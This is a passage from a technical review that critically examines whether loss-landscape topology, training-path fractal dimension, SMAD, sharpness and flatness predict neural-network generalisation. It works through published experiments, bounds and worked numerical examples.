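| Grid in a slice with three random directions | 30.1% | 51.1% | 62.3% |
| Points along many random directions | 31.8% | 55.7% | 67.6% |
| Jump and retrain | 39.2% | 58.2% | 72.1% |

The surroundings of a minimum therefore contain some information about test loss, and a slice captures less of it than retraining does. But these measurements are losses and accuracies, not topology. They also reveal the weight decay and augmentation used in training, both of which affect test loss, so the classifiers may partly be detecting how each network was trained. This is more likely with retraining, because the samples depend on the optimiser as well as on the surface.

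To measure the topology, Horoi and colleagues joined each sampled point to its 20 nearest neighbours and added the points in order of increasing loss. They then summed the squared lengths of the bars to get a quantity called total persistence. Networks with higher total persistence tended to have higher test loss. Horoi and colleagues wrote that generalisation "may be related to low topological activity" near the minimum.

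Weight decay is an obvious confounder. Total persistence was highest in networks trained without it and relatively low in those with the most. The researchers plotted all 108 networks together and didn't give a correlation among networks with the same weight decay. The pieces of their graph also may not correspond to pieces of a sublevel set, because they didn't measure the loss between neighbouring samples.

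### Merge trees with and without skip connections

Skip connections are a popular test case because they visibly change slices of deep networks' loss landscapes. Li and colleagues found that the landscape of a 56-layer network looked chaotic without skip connections and almost convex with them. They called the effect "fairly unnoticeable" for a 20-layer network.

Merge trees can detect smaller differences. In *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections, using four random seeds for each. In two-dimensional slices, the networks without skip connections had more saddle points but lower average persistence, a measure of average bar length. They averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 92% for those with skip connections.

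Xie and colleagues also studied physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labelled examples. They made the problem harder by raising the speed of the wave the network had to model. The number of saddle points rose again, but average persistence rose too, instead of falling as before, and the network's predictions failed at speeds of about 7 and above. Average persistence can fall when a surface becomes rougher because many shallow minima lower the average. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, however, studied physics-informed networks on two other equations and found slices that looked smooth and convex near the solution.

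Xie and colleagues say their ResNet results agree with earlier findings that skip connections smooth the landscape, "thereby improving generalization". Their experiments don't test whether smoothing improves generalisation, because they measured accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and adding skip connections changes more than the landscape. The physics-informed networks failed to solve their equation, which is a failure of training, not of generalisation. Xie and colleagues also note that they measured only connected components, not holes, and that even a slice along ten directions would fall far short of the full landscape.

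### The Saddle-Minimum Average Distance

The Landscaper package of Chen and colleagues reduces a merge tree to a single number, the Saddle-Minimum Average Distance:

SMAD = (1/|S|) · Σ (pᵢ/R) · (wᵢ/N)

The sum runs over the |S| minima whose branches join another branch. For each one, pᵢ is the height from the minimum to the saddle where its branch first joins another, and wᵢ is the number of grid points in its basin. R is the difference between the highest and lowest loss in the slice, and N is the total number of grid points. Chen and colleagues interpret a low SMAD as a sign of a smooth landscape with shallow, connected basins.

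Suppose we sample the one-weight landscape at 100 points with heights from 0 to 10. The two basins contain 30 and 20 points, and their minima are 3 and 2 below the ridge, so SMAD is ½ × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.065. We then add ten dents, each one point wide and 0.01 deep, to the outer slopes above the height of the ridge. The curve is rougher, but SMAD falls to about 0.011 because the average now includes ten terms close to zero.

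A perfectly smooth bowl is also a problem because it has no saddle, so the formula gives no value. If we count the highest point as a saddle, SMAD is 1, its largest possible value. A surface with many tiny dents can therefore have a low SMAD, even though a perfectly smooth bowl does not.

For ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, average SMAD was 0.0057 without skip connections, about 40 times the 0.00015 with them. The spread between seeds without skip connections was 0.0098, larger than the average. Since SMAD can't be negative, one or a few seeds with very high values probably account for much of the difference. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, by contrast, average persistence was higher with skip connections.

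SMAD also differed between three convolutional networks that Chen and colleagues trained to underfit, fit well and overfit CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference (percentage points) | SMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfit | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 | 0.234 |
| Well fit | 98.6% | 87.9% | 10.7 | 0.130 |
| Overfit | 100.0% | 55.3% | 44.7 | 0.294 |

The well-fit network had the highest test accuracy and the lowest SMAD, but the overfit network had both higher test accuracy and a higher SMAD than the underfit one. SMAD doesn't follow the generalisation gap either, because the underfit network had the smallest gap but only the middle SMAD. The networks were also trained differently. The underfit one trained for 5 epochs on 5,000 images with strong regularisation, the well-fit one for up to 80 epochs on the full training set, and the overfit one for 200 epochs on 1,000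 images with no regularisation. With one network of each kind, any of these differences could explain the SMAD values.

### Curvature and SMAD in language and chemistry models

Chen and colleagues argue that SMAD captures something curvature misses. Their example is a BERT model between 20,000 and 40,000 steps of training. The trace of its Hessian (the sum of the eigenvalues) rose tenfold, while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. They interpret this as the basin becoming steeper but simpler. But SMAD may have fallen just because a steeper slice covers a larger range of losses, R. Dividing by a larger R lowers SMAD even if every bump keeps its height. The example also doesn't cover how well the model performs on new data.

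Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of graph network, SchNet and DimeNet++, to predict ten molecular properties from the QM9 benchmark. For each property, they compared the difference in prediction error between the two networks with the differences in SMAD and in Hessian trace. SMAD had no significant correlation with performance. The trace had a rank correlation of −0.77, which they took to mean that less curved landscapes go with higher accuracy.

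Their published numbers support the opposite conclusion. Subtracting DimeNet++'s trace and error from SchNet's for each property reproduces the −0.77, and the minus sign then means that the network with the larger trace tended to have the lower error. The properties also have different units, so the ranking of the error differences depends partly on the choice of units. The result is weak evidence about curvature, and the lack of a correlation for SMAD counts against it as a general predictor of performance.

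### Six models and new chemical data

The strongest result for SMAD comes from graph networks that predict catalyst selectivity, meaning which of several possible products a reaction favours. Chen and colleagues trained six variants, which differed in data augmentation or input features, on reactions from the published literature. They then measured each variant's error on held-out literature reactions (in-distribution) and on a separate set of experiments (out-of-distribution).

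| Variant | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error | SMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.00068 |
| 10-fold augmentation | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00017 |
| 20-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.0022 |
| 100-fold augmentation | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.00072 |
| Added charge features | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00020 |
| Added quantum-chemical features | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.00047 |

The rank correlation between SMAD and out-of-distribution error was 0.928, with a p-value of 0.008. Chen and colleagues say SMAD could serve as a metric for out-of-distribution generalisation, but they urge caution because the sample was small. They recommend reading SMAD alongside other measures and testing it on more kinds of network and data, particularly in large-scale training.

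In-distribution error ranks the six variants almost as well as SMAD does, with a correlation of about 0.90. To show that SMAD adds information, Chen and colleagues predicted each variant's out-of-distribution error from the other five. With in-distribution error alone, the predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.135. Adding the logarithm of SMAD reduced this to 0.020.

The improvement looks large mainly because the baseline is poor. Simply guessing the average out-of-distribution error of the other five variants is off by only 0.041. The baseline does worse because of the variant without augmentation, which has an unusually high in-distribution error. A straight line through the other five predicts an out-of-distribution error of about 0.89 for this variant, but the actual error was 0.57. SMAD still beats guessing the average, but only by a factor of two, and the comparison uses six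 variants with a single SMAD value for each.

Every variant also had lower error on the out-of-distribution data than on the in-distribution data, so the experiment ranks models by their error on a second dataset and does not measure how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar data.

Chen and colleagues calculated these SMAD values from the loss on the held-out literature reactions, not the training loss, so the correlation is not evidence that the topology of the training landscape predicts generalisation. Using held-out reactions also weakens the practical case for SMAD as a measure that needs only training data, because anyone who has such reactions can measure the in-distribution error directly.

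## Does the shape of the training path predict the generalisation gap?

Path searches and slices explore the surface around a trained network, while other research studies the weights that SGD visits. With a constant learning rate, SGD usually keeps moving after the network has fitted its training data, because each small batch gives a slightly different slope. If we record the weights after every step, they form a cloud of points in weight space. Several papers report that networks with a lower-dimensional cloud have a smaller generalisation gap.

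Unlike most of the measures discussed so far, the dimension of this cloud also appears in a proven upper bound on the gap.

### How the dimension enters a bound

Suppose first that someone fixes a set W of weight settings before seeing any data. In 2020, Şimşekli and colleagues bounded the gap for such a set. The proof, as *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* outlines it, has three steps:

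1. Cover W with N balls of a small radius δ. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, all the settings in a ball have nearly the same loss.
2. At the centre of each ball, the training loss is an average over n independent examples, so it is rarely far from the expected loss on new data. The probability of a large difference falls exponentially with n.
3. Add up these probabilities for all N centres. This adds log N to the bound.

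A line of length 1 needs roughly 1/δ balls, and a square with sides of length 1 needs roughly 1/δ². In general, N grows like 1/δ to the power dim, where dim is the box-counting dimension of the set and need not be a whole number. For large enough n, the result holds with probability at least 1 − ζ:

gap(W) ≤ B · √((2 · dim · log(nL²) + log(1/ζ)) / n)

gap(W) is the largest amount by which the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss anywhere in W, and B is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 examples, B = L = 1 and ζ = 0.05, a set of dimension 2 gives a bound of about 0.03. If W is a solid region of weight space for the one-layer network in the random-label experiment, its dimension is 1,209,866 and the bound is about 23, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

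The weights on a training path depend on the training examples, so step 2 fails. SGD may move to exactly those weights where the training loss is misleadingly low. Later bounds therefore add a term for this dependence:

gap(W) ≲ B · √((dim · log n + I + log(1/ζ)) / n)

The symbol ≲ omits constant factors, and I is the total mutual information between the training set and the path. Any event that involves both has an actual probability and a probability it would have if the two were independent. I is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero if the training set has no effect on the path.

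This term can make the bound useless. Suppose each example is one of ten equally likely possibilities, and one can work out the exact training set from the path. Then I = n · log 10, so I/n is 2.3 for every n, and the bound always exceeds B. According to the survey, no usable estimate of the term exists for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

### Estimating the dimension from a tree

Şimşekli and colleagues needed restrictive assumptions about SGD to estimate the dimension. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, removed several of them by using persistent homology. If we connect points at ever larger distances, separate pieces merge until only one remains. The distances at which they merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links all the points. The estimate takes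 four steps:

1. Pick k of the recorded weight settings at random.
2. Build their minimum spanning tree and add up its edge lengths.
3. Repeat this for larger values of k.
4. Plot the logarithm of the total length against log k and fit a straight line with slope m. The estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m).

For example, 100 points in a 10 by 10 grid with a spacing of 0.1 have a tree with 99 edges and a total length of 9.9. A 20 by 20 grid covering about the same square, with a spacing of 0.05, has a tree with 399 edges and a total length of 19.95. Four times as many points give about twice the length, so the slope is log 2/log 4 = 0.5 and the dimension is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Extra points on a straight line only divide the same segment into smaller parts, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1.

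Despite its name, the persistent homology dimension is not a topological property. For any bounded set, it equals the upper box-counting dimension, which depends on distances. For example, the Koch curve, a jagged line with ever smaller corners, is topologically equivalent to a straight segment, but the segment has dimension 1 and the Koch curve has dimension log 4/log 3, or about 1.26.

A second problem is that a real training run visits finitely many points, and any finite set has a box-counting dimension of 0, because the number of balls needed to cover it stops growing once they are small enough to separate the points. The estimate is therefore a slope over a limited range of sample sizes, not the quantity in the theorem. It can also depend on which weights are used to represent a given function. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can leave the function unchanged while stretching the cloud of points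 in some directions and shrinking it in others. Points that filled a square may then lie in a long thin strip, which looks one-dimensional unless the sample is very dense.

Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions*, replaced the ordinary Euclidean distance between weights with one based on the loss:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) · Σ |ℓᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ(w′)|

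where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on training example i. Two weight settings that compute the same function are at distance zero, so rescaling has no effect. The new distance also removes the need to limit how fast the loss changes with the weights. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets*, later proved a bound that shrinks faster as n grows, with the same dimension and the same kind of information term.

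### The first correlations

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet, two fully connected networks and another convolutional network on standard image datasets, varying the learning rate and batch size. They estimated the dimension of each training path from its last 1,000 steps for AlexNet and its last 200 for the others. Networks whose paths had a lower dimension tended to have higher test accuracy.

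For AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, Kendall's coefficient between dimension and generalisation gap was 0.933 with a batch size of 64, 0.357 with 100 and 0.733 with 128. The coefficient is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. These comparisons keep the batch size fixed, but the learning rate still varies and could affect both the dimension and the gap.

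They also tried to reduce the dimension directly. While training a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, they estimated the dimension of the most recent steps and added it to the loss as a penalty. Test accuracy rose, and the difference was statistically significant at all but one of the learning rates they tested. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty changes every update to the weights and may have effects unrelated to dimension. The gains were largest where the network had trouble converging, which suggests that some of the improvement came from fitting the training data better.

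### Is the learning rate a confounder?

The learning rate sets the length of the SGD steps that make up the cloud, so it could easily affect the estimated dimension. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating the main experiments of Dupuis and colleagues with all 36 combinations of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained fully connected networks with five or seven layers to predict Californian house prices or classify MNIST digits, with ten random seeds per combination. They also trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with one seed.

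They trained each classifier until it fitted every training example, and the house-price networks until the loss had almost stopped falling. They then ran SGD for another 5,000 steps and estimated the dimension from those steps, using both kinds of distance. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap, measured as a difference in loss for house prices and in accuracy for images.

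| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Size of the final weights | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

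Nearly all the correlations for dimension are positive, as Birdal and colleagues and Dupuis and colleagues reported. In the image classifiers, though, the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is known before training starts, predicts the gap better than either dimension. It predicts poorly on the housing data. The size of the final weights has the strongest or joint strongest correlation in every row except the two for MNIST, where it is a close second. However, that correlation is positive for housing and negative for images.

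The exception for dimension is the loss-based version on AlexNet, where several networks trained with high learning rates had a very high dimension but a small generalisation gap. Dupuis and colleagues had found a positive correlation between dimension and the gap in this case, and Tan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Next, they calculated partial correlations. For each batch size, they used regression to remove the parts of the dimension and the gap that the learning rate could predict, then correlated what remained. Two networks and six batch sizes give 12 rank correlations for each dataset and kind of distance. The table counts them using a significance threshold of 0.05.

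| Distance and data | Significantly positive | Not significant | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, housing | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Loss-based, housing | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Euclidean, MNIST | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Loss-based, MNIST | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The learning rate can account for the Euclidean dimension's correlation with the generalisation gap in two thirds of the cases. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because more of its correlations remain significant. But on the housing data, most of these significant correlations are negative, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap. The positive correlations of 0.78 and 0.67 in the first table therefore come largely from differences between settings, and often reverse when one controls for those settings.

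In a third test, Tan and colleagues checked whether dimension and gap are related among networks that share a learning rate and batch size and differ only in random seed. They measured the conditional mutual information between the two quantities, then shuffled the values among networks with the same settings to see how large it would be by chance. They found no significant dependence in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but did find it in 20 of 24 on the housing data.

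With ten networks per setting, a test can easily miss a weak relationship, so the MNIST results don't prove independence. They do cast doubt on the positive partial correlations for MNIST, since regression may remove only part of the learning rate's effect, while comparing networks with the same learning rate removes all of it. The dependence on the housing data doesn't clearly support the theory either, because this test doesn't measure direction and many of the partial correlations there were negative.

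Noise in the estimates could hide a real relationship. Tan and colleagues trained some networks for 15,000 extra steps and estimated the dimension separately from each third of those steps. The average Euclidean dimension changed by less than 1%, but the ranking of the networks was less stable. For the five-layer MNIST networks, the Euclidean rankings from the first and last thirds had a correlation of 0.45. For AlexNet's loss-based dimension, the correlation was only 0.14, so which network appeared simpler depended heavily on when the dimension was measured.

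### Bad starts and wider networks

Tan and colleagues also compared networks trained from random starts with networks that had first memorised random labels, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The second group had larger generalisation gaps, so its paths should have had higher dimensions. They did for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with both kinds of distance. But for a five-layer network on MNIST and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the second group's paths had lower dimensions.

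In another experiment, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each. Test accuracy showed double descent, in which performance gets worse and then better as networks grow. The Euclidean dimension showed a similar pattern, but the generalisation gap moved steadily in one direction. The loss-based dimension was unstable and followed neither. So across widths, the Euclidean dimension was connected with test accuracy but not with the gap, which is the quantity in the theorem.

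The reversed results don't contradict the bounds, because a network can have a low dimension and a large gap if the information term is large. Tan and colleagues suggest that this term may dominate in some experiments. They also suggest that real training may not meet the theorems' technical assumptions.

They list several limits of their study. To match the theory, they used only plain SGD with a constant learning rate, without batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay. They took the narrow ranges of learning rates and batch sizes from the earlier work, and computing the loss-based dimension was too slow to allow many more runs. They also found no pattern that predicts when the dimension will fail.

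### Bounds for a finite number of steps

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoided the problem that finite sets have dimension zero. Instead of estimating how fast the spanning tree grows, they used the tree itself. Their lifetime sum, E_α, raises the length of each edge to the power α, which lies between 0 and 1, and adds the results. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

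gap(W) ≤ 2B · √(2 · log(1 + K · E_α) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B · √((I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n))

where K = 2 · (2L√n/B)^α. Steps that stay close together have short edges, which lower the first term. A second bound uses positive magnitude, a measure of how many distinct points the path seems to have at a given scale. For two points at distance r and scale s, it is 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

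Both quantities depend on distances, so they are no more topological than the dimension. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave much better empirical results than the dimension had.

The shape of the path, however, makes little difference to the first of these bounds. The bound holds for every α from 0 to 1, so we can choose α = 0. Each edge then counts as 1 whatever its length, and E₀ is the number of points minus one. With 5,000 points, 50,000 training examples and B = 1, as for an error rate, the first two terms add up to about 0.047. Even for the most complicated path, they need not add more than about 5 percentage points to the bound.

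Real gaps can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a gap of about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. If we apply the bound only to the final weights, there are no edges, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.009. The last term must cover almost the whole gap in both cases, and almost all of the difference between them. In this theorem, learning and memorising differ in how strongly the weights depend on the training data. The shape of the path could still correlate with the gap if it reflects this dependence, but the bound does not imply that correlation.

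### Replacing the information term

Tuci and colleagues replaced the information term with a measure of stability. Suppose we swap one training example and train again with the same random choices. Their parameter β limits how much this changes the loss on any input, on average over those random choices, when we compare each network on the old path with a suitable one on the new path. The bound on the expected gap is

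E[gap(W)] ≤ β^(1/3) · (2 + 2B + 2B · E[√(2 · log(1 + K · E_α))])

One can estimate every term in this formula, which was not true of the earlier bounds. But the bound covers only the average gap over repeated training runs, and it shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows. If β is 1/n, it falls roughly like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). With 50,000 examples and B = 1, the part that doesn't depend on the path alone comes to about 11 percentage points.

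To test how tight such bounds are, Tuci and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on a version of MNIST that represents images as graphs, then fine-tuned each for 500 steps on new examples. For the Vision Transformer, the largest gaps along the path were between 6 and 13 percentage points, and the bounds were between 68 and 105. For the graph network, the gaps were about 5 points and the bounds were between 48 and 76. A bound below 100 rules out some possible gaps, which is an achievement for a guarantee that covers a whole path.

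These numbers don't depend on the path's shape, though, because Tuci and colleagues replaced the topological quantity with a simpler limit based on the logarithm of the number of steps. They did this to avoid estimating how fast the loss changes with the weights. They also note that their estimates of β are optimistic, because they checked the change in loss on only 500 held-out examples instead of every possible input.

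A second experiment did measure the lifetime sum, over 5,000 steps, while varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples. The theory predicts that the lifetime sum should rise more steeply with the gap when there are more examples, and it did. However, the lifetime sum correlated less strongly with the gap as the dataset grew, especially for the graph network. Tuci and colleagues think this may be because larger datasets make it harder to reach a minimum. Varying the learning rate and batch size could also have introduced the kind of confounding that Tan and colleagues found.

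*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the topological bounds to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The extended bounds still contain an information term.

### From the path to the curvature around it

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop these bounds, reported in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that the topological measures can fail, and proposed a measure based on curvature. They studied training with learning rates so high that SGD overshoots in the most sharply curved directions. The loss keeps falling overall, but the weights move chaotically instead of settling at a point.

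The first experiments used networks with 12,960 weights, trained on MNIST with five learning rates and five batch sizes. Neither the Euclidean nor the loss-based persistent homology dimension tracked the generalisation gap, and the lifetime sums had only a weak positive correlation with it. The results were better for networks with 278,800 weights. When only one setting varied at a time, the persistent homology dimension from the last 5,000 training steps had the highest average correlation of all the measures. For a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the topological measures were useful with some optimisers and settings but not others.

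Their alternative, the sharpness dimension, uses the fact that a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement by |1 − ηh| in a direction with curvature h. To calculate it, sort these factors from largest to smallest and add up their logarithms until the total would become negative. Suppose the factors are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with logarithms 0.405, −0.105 and −0.693. The first two add up to 0.300, and the third would make the total negative, so the dimension is 2 + 0.300/0.693, or about 2.43. (The full definition takes the largest value over the region where training ends up and averages over the random batches.)

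The sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the gap for the smallest networks, and its estimates were the most consistent for GPT-2. But the learning rate appears in its formula, so the dimension will tend to change with the learning rate even if it has no effect on generalisation. Unlike Tan and colleagues' tests, the experiments don't compare networks with the same settings.

Tuci and colleagues also proved a bound that uses the sharpness dimension instead of the path's dimension. They stress that the sharpness dimension is smaller than the number of weights, but for an over-parameterised network it may be only slightly smaller. By Cooper's theorem, a smooth version of the 512-neuron network would have no curvature in 709,866 directions at a typical solution, if the network has any solutions. Each of these directions has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so they all count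 towards the dimension. With only 50,000 examples, the bound is then far above the largest possible loss.

*Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) proposes another fractal dimension as a predictor. The proposal is motivated by evidence that SGD's noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large random steps are more common than under a normal distribution.

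### Homotopy classes of training paths

Tamim's claim about homotopy classes is strictly topological, because a homeomorphism of weight space preserves whether two paths are homotopic. The paper allows the deformation between two paths with the same endpoints to pass through any point in weight space.

With this definition, there is only one class for each pair of endpoints. If γ₀ and γ₁ are two paths with the same start and the same end, then

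H(s, t) = (1 − t) · γ₀(s) + t · γ₁(s)

slides each point of the first path along a straight line to the matching point of the second. Weight space has no holes or walls, so nothing can block this deformation. All such paths are homotopic, and their homotopy class can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't.

In informal explanations, Tamim adds the condition that the paths must not cross high loss as one is deformed into the other. The deformation must then stay in a sublevel set, which can have holes. But if the ends are fixed, the two runs still finish at the same weights and so have the same test error. If the ends can move, every path can shrink to a point, so two paths are homotopic exactly when they lie in the same connected component. Mode connectivity experiments already address whether they do.

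The reported experiment trained 100 two-layer networks on MNIST from different random starting points, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and four batch sizes. Tamim sorted their training paths into seven classes:

| Class | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 98.1% ± 0.3 |
| 2 | 28 | 97.8% ± 0.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 94.2% ± 0.5 |
| 4 to 7 | 22 in total | Below 92% |

Tamim concludes that networks in the same class differ in accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points and networks in different classes by more than 3. But the average accuracies of the two largest classes differ by only 0.3 points, about as much as networks within each class do. Tamim describes the third class as underfitted, so its lower accuracy reflects a failure to fit the training data, not a larger generalisation gap. A low learning rate could explain the underfitting without topology.

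The networks also start and finish at different weights, so the paper's definition of homotopy does not apply to them. The published code instead compares two runs by checking, at each step, the loss along the straight line between the two networks. It rejects the pair if the loss ever exceeds a threshold, 0.3 in this experiment. Even a correct version of this test could only show that one deformation fails, since another might avoid the high loss.

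As published, the test can't produce the seven classes. Tamim's recorded paths include the random starting weights, where a ten-class network performs at chance and has a loss of about 2.3. That is far above the 0.3 cutoff, so the code would reject every pair at the first step and put each of the 100 networks in its own class.

Tamim's fitted line, with a reported R² of 0.82, doesn't match the reported results either. The line is gap = −0.034 × persistence + 0.12, which gives a negative gap whenever persistence is above about 3.5. For networks with persistence above 50, Tamim reports a gap of 1%, but the line gives less than −1.58.

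## Do flatness and volume explain what topology does not?

A minimum is flat if the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. According to the volume hypothesis, good solutions fill far more of weight space than bad ones, so almost any search will find one that generalises well. Flatness and volume both depend on distances in weight space, which topology ignores.

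### Flat minima and batch size

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed the link between flatness and generalisation in the 1990s. One argument for it is that rounding the weights at a flat minimum hardly changes the loss, so a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network. According to the theory of minimum description length, models with shorter descriptions generalise better.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea with an experiment on batch size. They trained six networks until the loss stopped improving, with batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set, and repeated each run five times. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest training loss and calculated

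100 · (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

Within the box, each weight w could change by up to 0.001 · (|w| + 1). TIMIT, in the table, is a set of speech recordings.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
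| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases. But batch size could affect both without sharpness causing the drop in accuracy. Larger batches mean fewer updates in each pass through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small batches also take the weights farther from their starting point. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. The link with sharpness can also reverse. In the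 VGG experiment of Li, Xu and colleagues, the large-batch solution with weight decay looked flatter than the small-batch one but still generalised worse.

### The same function at a sharper minimum

A more basic objection is that one can make a minimum sharper without changing any of the network's predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks.

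Take the earlier network with one ReLU neuron, which outputs v · max(0, u·x), and train it on one example with input 1 and answer 6. For positive u, the squared loss is (uv − 6)². At any solution, its second derivative is 2v² in the u direction and 2u² in the v direction, and the mixed derivative is 2uv = 12. The Hessian therefore has one eigenvalue of zero, along the curve uv = 6, and one of 2(u² + v²), across it. Now multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10:

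| | u = 2, v = 3 | u = 20, v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for positive x | 6x | 6x |
| Curvature in the u direction | 18 | 0.18 |
| Curvature in the v direction | 8 | 800 |
| Largest curvature in any direction | 26 | 800.18 |

The largest curvature has risen about 31-fold, but the network's error on any test set is exactly the same. Larger factors would raise the curvature without limit. Dinh and colleagues proved that this works at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided the Hessian there is not zero. Every such flat minimum therefore has arbitrarily sharp counterparts that generalise equally well.

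In this example, rescaling can't make the minimum arbitrarily flat, because 2(u² + v²) is at least 24 when uv = 6. One could therefore try comparing only the flattest version of each network. This doesn't work with weight normalisation, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately, because Dinh and colleagues showed that every minimum then also has equivalent versions that are arbitrarily flat.

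Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size, much as filter normalisation does for slices. The rescaling objection also doesn't rule out a correlation between sharpness and test error among networks that people train in practice. Wu and colleagues replied to the objection that training usually starts and ends at small weights, so it rarely reaches the extreme rescaled versions. Measurements are needed to establish whether the correlation exists.

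### Sharpness and test error in trained networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness in three groups of larger networks:

- 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
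- 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, almost all of them further trained on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict test error on ImageNet. On unusual images such as sketches, flatter models consistently did worse.
- 50 BERT models trained on MNLI with different random seeds. No correlation was above 0.04, even on a part of HANS where test errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

Many of these networks had not fitted their training data closely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper minima tended to have higher test error. But across all the ResNets, Kendall's coefficient was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the networks' outputs. The Vision Transformers showed no strong positive correlation,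 even among those trained with the same augmentation.

The learning rate is a likely confounder. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima in these experiments, and they often improve accuracy when a network starts from random weights. But when a network was pretrained on a much larger dataset, a high learning rate can destroy useful features and reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar images. Flatness can therefore correlate with either better or worse generalisation, depending on whether a higher learning rate helps or harms the network.

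No single definition of sharpness can be a good guide to test error for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a good guide to test error when the correct answer depends on only a few inputs. Its worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute coefficient, which is a better guide when the answer depends about equally on many inputs.

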